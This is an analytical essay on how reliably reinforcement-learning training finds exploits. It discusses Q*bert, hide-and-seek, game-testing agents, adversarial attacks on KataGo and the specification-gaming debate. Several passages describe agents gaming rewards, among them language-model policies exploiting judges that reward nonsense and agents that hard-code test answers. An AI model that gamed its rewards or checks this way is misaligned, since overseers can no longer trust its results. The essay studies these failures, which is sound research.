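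*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) replicates little of OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Its seekers are drones that learned to fly in through the windows, so they didn't need ramps or boxes. Its hiders trained for 3.3 million steps, whereas OpenAI's hiders needed 25 million games, or about 6 billion moves, to start building shelters.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a later version of the game, uses a model pretrained on large amounts of general data instead of training from scratch. One hider plays one seeker. Both see only a generated first-person view of the arena, and they act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviews its play and writes down lessons for later rounds. The hider built a shelter within about 20 games, and the seeker used a ramp to cross walls within about 50.

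*AgentGarten* warns against using this comparison to measure how efficiently the two kinds of agent learn, because the 2019 agents started with random weights, while the pretrained ones had already learned what ramps and walls are for. The result comes from a single recorded run, and surfing is not among the behaviours the paper describes.

General knowledge may make surfing harder to find. A model that has learned how people move boxes is unlikely to try pushing one while standing on it, because that doesn't work in the real world. The 2019 agents had no such knowledge. But the comparison doesn't test this idea fairly, because 50 games is a very short run and the programs that the pretrained agents use to move may not let them push themselves in mid-air.

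## How much can a few training runs tell us?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per game, and OpenAI plotted three seeds of hide-and-seek. One success in three runs proves that an algorithm can find an exploit, but three runs are too few for a good estimate of how often it does.

### Each run as a trial

If each run of an algorithm has the same probability p of finding a given exploit within its training budget, and the runs are independent, then n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

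| Discovery rate p | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 3 | 70% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one run in ten finds an exploit, three runs will miss it 73 per cent of the time.

The formula fails if the runs all share something that keeps them from finding the exploit, such as a reward setting that makes it worthless. Then p is zero for every run, and extra runs don't help.

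### When every run misses

If none of n runs finds the exploit, p could be zero or well above it. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which n misses in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 100 runs without a find, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3 per cent.

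The rule of three is too crude for small experiments. If ten runs all miss an exploit, the rule puts the upper limit on the algorithm's success rate at 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent. If three runs all miss it, the rule gives 100 per cent, while the exact limit is 63 per cent. OpenAI's evolution strategy missed the Q\*bert scoring bug in all three of its five-hour runs, but it might still find the bug in more than half of such runs.

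### What the published counts allow

Canonical ES found the bug in one of three runs. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that a run finds it is 0.8 to 91 per cent. At the lower end, the probability of one or more finds in three runs is 2.5 per cent, and at the upper end, the probability of one or none is also 2.5 per cent.

The rate for OpenAI's version could be anything up to 63 per cent, which covers most of that range, so the Q\*bert results don't show which of the two finds the bug more often. Three runs each could hardly have shown it, because even the most lopsided result possible, three finds against none, could be chance. If the algorithms were equally likely to find the bug and three of the six runs found it, all three would be canonical ES runs one time in 20, and all three would come from the same algorithm one time in ten.

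A larger experiment could test whether canonical ES finds the bug more often than OpenAI's version. If the true rates are a third of runs for the first and a tenth for the second, by a standard calculation it would need nearly 50 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 4,000 processor hours per run, the experiment would take almost 400,000 processor hours.

The one-in-three figure is probably also too high because people calculate a discovery rate only after a run has found the exploit. If 100 teams each train an algorithm three times on a game with a bug that the algorithm finds in 1 per cent of runs, about three teams will find it, and each will report a discovery rate of one in three. The other 97 will report nothing, because they won't know the bug exists.

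The Montezuma's Revenge counts are far more informative. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore runs that finished the first level, the best game used the treasure room curse. The exact method used for Q\*bert gives an interval of about 78 to 96 per cent for runs that finished the level, and 41 to 61 per cent for all 100 runs.

These counts are also enough to tell two versions of the program apart. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave Go-Explore some knowledge of the game, none of its 50 best games used the curse, which puts the rate below 6 per cent. Even allowing for the uncertainty, the settings had a large effect on how often the best game used the curse, though they may have had less effect on how often a run triggered it.

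OpenAI doesn't say how many of its three seeds learned box surfing. Even if all three did, the discovery rate could be as low as 37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### Thirty games by one policy

A paper that reports 30 rollouts from each of three training runs has 90 scores but only three trials of whether training finds an exploit.

The policy that found the Q\*bert bug used it in 8 of its 30 rollouts, so it would probably use the bug in between 12 and 46 per cent of a much longer series of games. Pooling the games of all three runs, and assuming that the other two policies never used the bug, would give 8 in 90 and an interval of about 4 to 17 per cent. That interval is too narrow as an estimate of how often training runs find the bug, and too low as an estimate of how often the policy that found it uses it.

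The same confusion affects how Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their two algorithms. They sorted each algorithm's three runs by mean score, paired best with best and worst with worst, and ran a significance test on the 30 scores from each policy in a pair. The test shows whether two particular policies differ. On Q\*bert after one hour, the best canonical policy scored 8,000 in every game and the best OpenAI policy scored 8,275 in every game. A test on these 60 scores would give a highly significant result, but there are only two numbers to compare, and training both algorithms again could easily reverse their order.

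In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured variation between training runs separately from variation between games played by the same policy. They trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari games and played 100 games with every finished policy. In Space Invaders, the scores had two peaks only when pooled across seeds. On Q\*bert, even the scores of a single policy had two peaks when it was trained with A2C (a close relative of A3C whose copies update in step). The mean was 2,425, but hardly any game had a score near it. The other two algorithms didn't show this pattern on Q\*bert, so Clary and colleagues doubt that the game causes it.

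An exploit can produce a wide spread of scores either because a few runs found it or because every run finds it occasionally. Separating the scores by run shows which happened.

In some experiments, how much a few training runs can tell us depends on the kind of policy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested whether the performance of robot arms trained on human examples varied more between seeds than between repeated tests of the same policy. For one model, different seeds gave almost identical success rates, 98 of 150 attempts against 32 of 50. For another, SmolVLA, the seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all.

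Testing one policy more thoroughly cannot make up for having too few training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two reward designs, three seeds each, and measured behavioural dependence. Every run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls, but with one design the effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds. Although each measurement was sound for its own policy, any one alone would have been a poor guide to the reward design's effect.

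### How much the seed matters

Researchers have known for years that the random seed can decide whether training goes well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show much larger gaps than others, so this result probably exaggerates the typical gap. It still shows that averages over five seeds can mislead, and five was a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed used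 five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. They found that reliably estimating the median score across games, the usual summary, took roughly 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had 3 to 10. Computing time makes it hard to do that many runs. By their figures, five runs on each of about 50 games took more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time under the standard protocol.

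Two training runs with the same seed can diverge because some graphics-processor calculations come out slightly differently each time. Repeating a seed therefore doesn't guarantee that an exploit will reappear.

A few training runs can still be misleading. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed and most of the others did well. A researcher who trained PPO three times on that task would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

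They also explain why the error bars in most papers don't show this. A standard error or confidence interval describes how well the average is known, so it shrinks towards zero as runs are added, even though the runs still differ just as much from one another. On the pendulum task, even the wider band of one standard deviation around the mean missed the cluster of failed runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games with sticky actions. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs averaged 17 per cent of the range of possible scores for DQN and 14 per cent for Rainbow. Rainbow's near-worst runs still beat DQN's near-best ones, so a large enough difference between algorithms can be detected despite the variation between seeds.

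Rare exploits are a harder case, because the statistics that researchers recommend for noisy scores discard them. Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. Tanaka and Mahmood's range ignores the top and bottom 5 per cent. If 3 runs in 100 on some game found a million-point bug, neither number would move much. (Tanaka and Mahmood also draw the learning curve of every run, and there the three would stand out.)

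Other 2026 papers add detail to the picture:

- *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach goals on an 8-by-8 grid. With identical settings and similar training scores, their success in tests ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. One seed did clearly better in training than the two that came top in the test, and finished sixth.
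- *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds per method. On a simulated gene therapy task, the seeds of one method fell into a tight group with low scores and a loose group with higher ones, and 16 of the 50 seldom or never completed the key step. The mean concealed the split.
- *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared 3 seeds with 20. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20, because the first three runs had happened to agree.

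*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), however, found little difference between seeds when agents learned to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. The average variance of the success rate was between 0.001 and 0.006, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 3 to 8 percentage points. The runs may have ended up so alike because they all learned from the same recordings and the agents did no exploring of their own. An agent that gathers its own data can drift early on into a part of the game that other runs never see, and finding an exploit depends on that kind of luck.

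Almost all of this evidence concerns scores, and high variance in scores doesn't prove that exploit discovery varies as much. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) did count exploits, though in language-model training, where automated judges sometimes rewarded nonsense answers. The policies learned to exploit one judge in all three seeds and another in only one of three. Each seed also began from a differently prepared policy, so the runs differed in more than training randomness. The best predictor of the exploit was how often the starting policy already produced the nonsense answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Measuring those two rates can take much less computation than counting finds over hundreds of runs, but it requires knowing the flaw in advance.

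### One agent in 512

The largest count of rare outcomes comes from a study of which goals agents learn, which did not involve exploits. Researchers trained agents in a simplified maze game to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the random seed. They then gave each of the 512 agents a choice between objects that differed in shape and colour. Training did not specify whether shape or colour mattered, so the agents could learn to pursue either.

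Only one of the 512 agents preferred a white gem to a yellow line while moving through the maze as competently as the rest. If the true rate is 1 in 512, ten training runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of producing such an agent. The rate is uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with true rates from about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent.

The researchers didn't predict this oddity. They tested every agent in 11 situations, searched the results for outliers and found around ten. If ten of the agents were unusual in some way, ten runs would have included at least one of them about 18 per cent of the time. Strange behaviour in general can therefore be fairly common even when each kind is very rare. The same may be true of exploits in a game with many bugs, where a few runs could easily turn up one bug without revealing the others.

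### How many runs a rare exploit needs

Solving the discovery formula for n gives the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the exploit at least once: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Discovery rate p | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 512 | 1,533 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 1 per cent of runs discover an exploit, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With the evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug, 300 runs on a single game would take 1.2 million processor hours. They would take far less computing time on a fast rewritten version of the game, like those in JAXtari, if the rewrite preserved the bug.

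The figure of 300 runs also depends on the experimenter noticing the exploit whenever a run learns it. The Q\*bert policy used its exploit in only 8 of 30 games, so someone who watched one game per run would usually miss it. At that detection rate, about 1,100 runs would be needed.

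## Does searching for exploits on purpose find what ordinary training misses?

If only one training run in a hundred learns an exploit, finding it by training the same agent 300 times takes a lot of compute. Game companies have a similar problem finding bugs in their own games, and several have tried changing what they reward the agent for. Rewarding an agent for reaching new places, or only for scoring in ways that no earlier agent used, gives it an incentive to abandon the behaviour that ordinary training settles on.

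Testing also removes two of the obstacles to finding a flaw. Exploiting the flaw does not have to earn more reward than ordinary play, and the training updates do not have to preserve the behaviour. A testing agent only has to trigger the flaw once, as long as a program or a person records it.

### Rewarding progress and new ground

*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) that used a conventional reward, giving agents points for getting closer to a goal. The team had planted a wall that characters could walk through, and the agents learned to use it. A scripted agent missed it. Scripted agents usually follow a navigation mesh, a map of where designers expect characters to walk, which would not include a route through a wall. The learning agents also found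 all five planted traps, places where a character gets stuck.

The wall provided a shortcut, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal had a reason to use it. But most bugs in a large map are far from the shortest route. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) therefore removed the goal and rewarded agents only for going to rarely visited places.

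The map was 500 metres square, with jumps, climbable walls and lifts. The program kept a list of points that any agent had reached, all at least five metres apart. Reaching a new point earned a reward of about 0.5, and the reward for returning to that point fell steadily to zero by the 500th visit. PPO trained one policy on the experience of 320 agents at once. Each one-minute episode began at a point on the list, usually a rarely visited one, much as Go-Explore returns to a saved situation before exploring further.

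For comparison, the team let agents move at random from starting points chosen in the same way. These agents reached only the easily accessible areas and did not complete the harder climbs even with extra time. The trained agents covered about 90 per cent of the map in 24 hours.

An agent can reach a place without revealing a bug there, so the team added simple checks. Designers drew a boundary around the playable area, and the program saved the path of any agent that crossed it. This caught a wall segment that the team had deliberately made passable. It also caught a flaw the team had not planned, a gap between two objects where characters got stuck until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

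The program also counted how many episodes ended at each spot, because a spot where unusually many agents run out of time is probably a trap. This check found every planted trap and one unintended gap between platforms. A chart of the connections between points showed a corner that agents could climb without taking the lift.

The program could find each of these flaws whether or not it raised a score. But Gordillo and colleagues did not run a score-seeking agent on the same map, so their experiment shows only that a curiosity-driven agent covers more of the map than one that moves randomly.

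Later systems explore maps faster. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments* (2022) reports that Go-Explore covered far more of a map than reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus, and explored a world 1.5 km by 1.5 km in 10 hours on one machine. That is nine times the area of the EA map, though the two may differ in difficulty. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that curious agents working together covered more of a game than a single agent, in less time. Coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs, and a comparison on games with known bugs shows how reliable it is.

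### Seventy-six known bugs

*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combined evolution with reinforcement learning to train game-testing agents both to win and to explore. An agent has to make progress to reach the later parts of a game, but if it is trained only to win, it visits little besides the winning route. Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

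Three finds don't show how many bugs Wuji missed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *GBGallery* by putting 76 real bugs back into five games from the Chinese company NetEase: a basketball game, a tower defence game, a tank battle and parts of two online role-playing games. They ran five testing methods on each game, with five 12-hour runs per method. The table converts their percentages into the average number of bugs each method triggered across the five games, with one run per game.

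| Method | What it seeks | Bugs found, of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | Nothing | 11.4 | 15.0% |
| A2C | Reward | 12.6 | 16.6% |
| DQN | Reward | 14.2 | 18.7% |
| A2C with random network distillation | Reward and novelty | 17.2 | 22.6% |
| Wuji | Winning and exploring | 17.6 | 23.2% |

Trained on reward alone, A2C found only about one more bug than random play, and on average it visited a slightly smaller share of the possible game states. Adding a novelty bonus increased the number of bugs A2C found by more than a third. The difference between that method and Wuji is too small to be meaningful with five runs per game.

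Sometimes the reward steered agents away from a bug. In the tower defence game, two bugs appear only if the player destroys all their own towers. The screen then shows an attack strength of 10 when it should show 0, and the game gives the destroyed towers the wrong level. Agents gain reward for building towers and lose it for destroying them, so only random play found either bug.

Random play, however, never triggered two other bugs in the same game, which involve skills that become available only in the last 45 seconds. Some of the trained agents did, because they had learned to play well enough to get that far.

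In Justice Online, one of the role-playing games, each method found about two of the 11 bugs per run, but the runs differed so much that all 25 together found nine. Four of those turned up only in random play. Li and colleagues explain that these four bugs lie in states where the agent could already have completed the mission. The trained agents finished the mission to collect its large reward and never reached those states.

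Across all five games, all methods' runs together found 40 of the 76 bugs and missed the other 36. One of the missed bugs is in the tank game, where a healing skill meant for friendly tanks also heals any enemy within its small range. A tank that gets that close to an enemy usually doesn't survive long enough to heal anyone. Several of the basketball bugs require a special shot during a collision, and the computer-controlled defenders try to avoid collisions.

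Code coverage, the amount of the program's code that had run, differed little between the methods and often stopped rising within 30 minutes. The share of game states visited tracked the number of bugs found more closely than either measure of code coverage in three of the five games. It tied with one of those measures in Justice Online and did worse than one in the tower defence game. In that game, Wuji found more bugs than random play, even though Wuji visited the fewest states and random play the most.

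### Paying for each strategy only once

The clearest comparison between ordinary training and deliberate search comes from EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to score against the game's computer-controlled goalie. Before release, EA's human testers look for shots that the goalie nearly always misses, because a player who finds one can use it in every match.

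The team first trained 20 agents in the ordinary way, changing only the random seed. The agents earned rewards for goals and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots. Nine learned the same snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 learned the same backhand from the right.

Next, the team trained ten agents one after another. Once an agent had learned a strategy, later agents got no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of the position that agent had used. The ten agents found the two familiar strategies and eight others. Training them all took 14 hours on one PC.

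The algorithm, the controls and the goalie were the same in both experiments, so the change of reward explains the difference. None of the eight extra strategies appeared in the 20 ordinary runs, so the discovery rate of each is below about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and could be close to zero. Ordinary training converges on the shots that earn the most reward, and adding runs won't help much if a strategy always earns slightly less than the snapshot or the backhand.

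When Fuchs and colleagues first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in hours-long sessions. The experiment used an older version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The team doesn't report finding an exploit that the testers had missed, so the evidence shows only that the method can reproduce some of the testers' work.

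The method also misses some strategies. Two sequences of agents started from different seeds found mostly the same strategies, but each found at least one that the other didn't. In a sequence of 30 agents, 11 never reached a scoring rate of 10 per cent, and the last 11 added only three usable strategies. One agent shot from either of two positions depending on where it started. The program recorded the average position, and about a third of the agent's shots came from outside the blocked circle, so a later agent could still have earned reward for the same shots.

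### What a detector can recognize

The hockey agents also found ways to score without shooting. The program missed these goals at first because it recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot. Fuchs and colleagues fixed the recording and note that an exploit is hard to define before anyone has seen it.

A bug that doesn't change the score needs a separate detector. Li and colleagues built one for each kind of bug in their collection:

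- For crashes, the program checks whether the game has shut down.
- For freezes, it checks whether an action finishes within a time limit, or whether the game has entered a state known to freeze it.
- For errors in the game's logic, it checks rules written into the code, such as a limit on the number of towers.
- For balance problems, it compares numbers with a sensible range. A monster with far too much health would fail this test.
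- For display errors, it compares what the player's screen shows with what the game server has calculated.

These detectors relied on knowledge that a tester of a new game wouldn't have, because the team had put the bugs into the games and knew what triggered each one. The 23 per cent that Wuji found is therefore the share of known bugs it reached, and it would probably have reported fewer without that help. A game that overstates a player's attack strength still runs normally, and a detector can catch the error only if someone has supplied the correct value. Zheng and colleagues took a more general approach, deriving four detectors from a study of 1,349 real bugs in commercial games, but detectors based on past bugs will tend to catch new bugs that resemble the old ones.

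According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the agent that explores a game and the detector that judges its play can be separate programs. A studio could then improve one without retraining the other. It could also run a new detector on any recordings it had kept of its agents' earlier games.

Language models can do part of the detector's job, because they can read a game's documentation and compare it with what happens. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, which uses a language model to play the game and to help a person judge whether something has gone wrong. It completed 95 per cent of 20 tasks in two large online role-playing games and found four previously unknown bugs. TITAN works through assigned tasks, so it could still miss a flaw that no task leads to. The *GBQA* benchmark tests whether language models can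 find bugs on their own, using 30 games with 124 verified bugs.

The hockey system can report that a shot beats the goalie, but people still have to judge whether the designers meant that shot to work.

### Training against one opponent

The goalie is part of the game and also an opponent, so EA's search was partly a search for weaknesses in another player's behavior. Researchers call an agent an adversarial policy when it is trained to exploit an opponent that is itself a trained policy.

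Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They took simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play, froze their weights, and trained new agents to beat them. The new agents needed less than 3 per cent as many training steps as their victims.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker barely blocked. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did much better. The runner's mistakes therefore came from how its network reacted to an unfamiliar sight, not from a flaw in the physics or the rules.

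Searching for exploits is much easier against a victim with fixed weights than in self-play. In hide-and-seek, each team's progress changed the problem the other faced. A fixed victim makes the same kinds of mistake throughout training, so the attacker can keep refining one trick. The attacker also has less to learn, because it needs to beat only one opponent.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The board game Go is a more demanding test, because simulated robots that fall over are not very strong players. KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search effort in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

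In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can never fill both.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Many Go players considered this a technicality. After the team gave KataGo a defence against early passing, further training produced an attack that captures stones.

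In this cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere, as though the ring were safe. By the time KataGo responds, it can no longer save the ring, and it loses a large part of its position at once.

The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, a much larger share than Gleave and colleagues needed. The attacker could also use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It isn't a strong player in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

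Vast amounts of self-play had not removed this weakness, probably because both sides use the same network. To expose the mistake, one copy of KataGo would have to surround a ring and capture it, but a copy that wrongly rates rings as safe has no reason to attack one. It also doesn't need the trick, since it can win half its games against itself with ordinary good moves. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the hiders' shelters left the seekers with little reward until they tried something new.

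More self-play runs might not have helped either. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs. These programs were trained separately but had a similar weakness, so training more of them in the same way would probably have reproduced it.

The win rates come only from attackers that had already learned the exploit, so it is less clear how reliably a deliberate attack finds the weakness.

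### Retraining does not work like a bug fix

KataGo's developers responded to the attack by adding positions from it to KataGo's training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. Newly trained cyclic attackers beat all three defences.

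The researchers further trained an attacker from May 2023 against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker and another to KataGo's training data. The researchers then adapted the May 2023 attacker again. The new attacker builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

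Tseng and colleagues take the lower win rates as a sign that the extra training makes attacks harder and may reduce the number that work. But KataGo still lost more than half its games to an opponent using a version of a trick its developers had known about for over a year. The results only cover KataGo up to May 2024, so they don't show whether its 2026 networks can still be beaten this way.

A flaw in a game's code is easier to correct than a weakness in a policy, which can't be fixed by changing a single line of code. If a programmer fixed the error that keeps Q\*bert's platforms blinking, the exploit would stop working for every player, from every starting position. Retraining KataGo on certain rings helps it with those rings, but it can still misjudge a ring of another shape.

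Checking whether a fix worked is difficult in both cases. After a change to the hockey goalie, the agent that found an exploit may fail because the goalie moves slightly differently, even though a human could still adapt the shot and score. Training a new agent doesn't show whether the exploit is gone either, because the agent may find a different strategy first. Fuchs and colleagues therefore recommend that a human tester try the original exploit again by hand.

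## What do missed exploits say about the flaws nobody has found?

A human tester can try a known exploit to see whether it still works, but nobody can do this for a flaw that no player or agent has used. The only evidence about such flaws is a record of training runs in which nothing odd happened, and researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

Some think that optimization tends to find whatever flaws a game has. If so, an agent that misses a flaw has usually searched too little, and a long search by a strong algorithm that finds no flaws is good evidence that the game has none. Others think that trained agents leave most of their environment unexplored, including its flaws, so even thousands of runs without an exploit may be very weak evidence that a game has no flaws.

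### Why a miss might mean too little search

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* makes the fullest case that optimization finds flaws, with 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and their co-authors argue that people overestimate how well a score captures what they want, and that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which let them move quickly without walking.

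Fixing one flaw often exposed another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. His program put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. After they corrected the model, the program broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving what the designer wanted. For example, a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. They argue that when a reward is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer algorithm would miss. The poorer algorithm would then behave more as the designer intended.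 On this view, a weak algorithm's failure to find exploits gives no reassurance that a stronger one won't find any.

They also expect the number of flaws to grow as tasks become more complex, because there is more room for assumptions that designers make without noticing. For example, a designer may assume that the software behind a traffic system has no security holes.

Neither work claims that a search will find every flaw. Krakovna and colleagues say only that a very good algorithm might find one. Some learning algorithms are proven to end up with the best possible policy, so they must find any exploit that policy uses. This seems to support the stronger claim that enough search finds every flaw.

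### Why agents might leave flaws alone

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains why those proofs don't carry over to real agents. It uses the example of value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every situation and repeatedly passes each estimate back to the situations that lead to it. In the two-room game from the first section, the lever's 100 points per pull would spread back along the corridor, one tile at a time, until the estimates in the left room favoured the lever over the bell.

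The proof works because value iteration updates every situation, whether or not an agent has been there. In Turner's example, a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, and value iteration would eventually send you there to take it. A real agent learns only from what it has tried, and it would soon destroy itself if it tried every possible action. So real agents don't explore that way, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

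Turner also says that in algorithms such as PPO, reward makes the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely to run again. An exploit the agent has never performed gets no such reinforcement, however many points it would earn.

Turner was arguing against a different idea, though. Many people expected trained agents to want reward for its own sake, and so to choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner thought this unlikely. He has since stressed that he was not denying that agents find unintended solutions, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. He and Krakovna could therefore agree about every example on her list. His essay adds a reason not to take "training maximizes reward" to mean that training will find the largest reward available.

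Gwern Branwen, whose collection of such anecdotes contributed to Krakovna's list, disagrees with Turner. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest exceptions to Turner's account are agents that plan, such as AlphaZero, which examines possible future moves before it chooses one. A planner can discover an exploit it has never carried out. In the two-room game, the first pull of the lever comes on the twelfth move, so an agent that plans 12 moves ahead can compare the lever's 100 points with the bell's 12 and will choose the lever in its first game.

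An agent that plans 11 moves ahead does not find the lever and rings the bell. To find a flaw, a planner also needs a model of the game that contains it, and a model built from the agent's own experience contains only what the agent has come across. Even a perfect model may not be enough. KataGo has the exact rules of Go and searches ahead on every move, but it still lost to the cyclic attack.

### What the lists leave out

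Lists of exploits can't settle the disagreement because they leave out the runs that missed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents a selection of "greatest hits" from 90 anecdotes submitted in response to a call on mailing lists. A researcher whose program evolved for a month without finding an available loophole had nothing to submit, and probably didn't know the loophole existed.

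Krakovna's list grew from 30 examples in April 2018 to about 60 two years later, partly because more people had heard of it. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, mentions that a burst of attention brought in new submissions.

Suppose the simulators in one field of research have 600 flaws, training finds all of them, and researchers report a tenth of what it finds. In another field, the simulators have 60,000 flaws, training finds 1 per cent of them, and researchers again report a tenth. Both fields end up with 60 reported examples. If training finds no flaws in a simulator, the simulator is probably sound in the first field, but in the second field that result is almost no evidence of soundness.

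Lehman and his co-authors say that most stories of algorithms finding exploits are never published either, because researchers see them as a nuisance, fix the bug and carry on. The lists therefore undercount the exploits that algorithms have found, which strengthens the case that optimization finds flaws. But nobody knows how large the undercount is, and nobody has counted the exploits that algorithms missed.

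The wording of the anecdotes shows that some flaws are much easier for a search to find than others. When Robert Feldt evolved a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Robots in the game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. Peter Krcah's creatures, which he scored by how high their centre of gravity rose, only "occasionally" evolved into tall towers that stood still.

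One of the stories suggests a reason for such differences. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected the textbook solution, in which the robot steers by small corrections to either side, but many robots spun towards the light instead. They found that a huge range of settings produced spinning, while only a tiny part of the possible settings produced the textbook solution. Both behaviours were legitimate, but some exploits should likewise be much easier to find than others. Falling over works for almost any tall creature, while the Q\*bert bug needs a particular sequence of moves. A search will nearly always find the first kind and may never find the second, so the easy exploits already found are a poor guide to how many hard ones remain.

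Researchers have counted misses as well as finds for only a few flaws, such as the treasure room curse and the 76 bugs that Li and colleagues put back into NetEase's games.

### Exploits that look like good play

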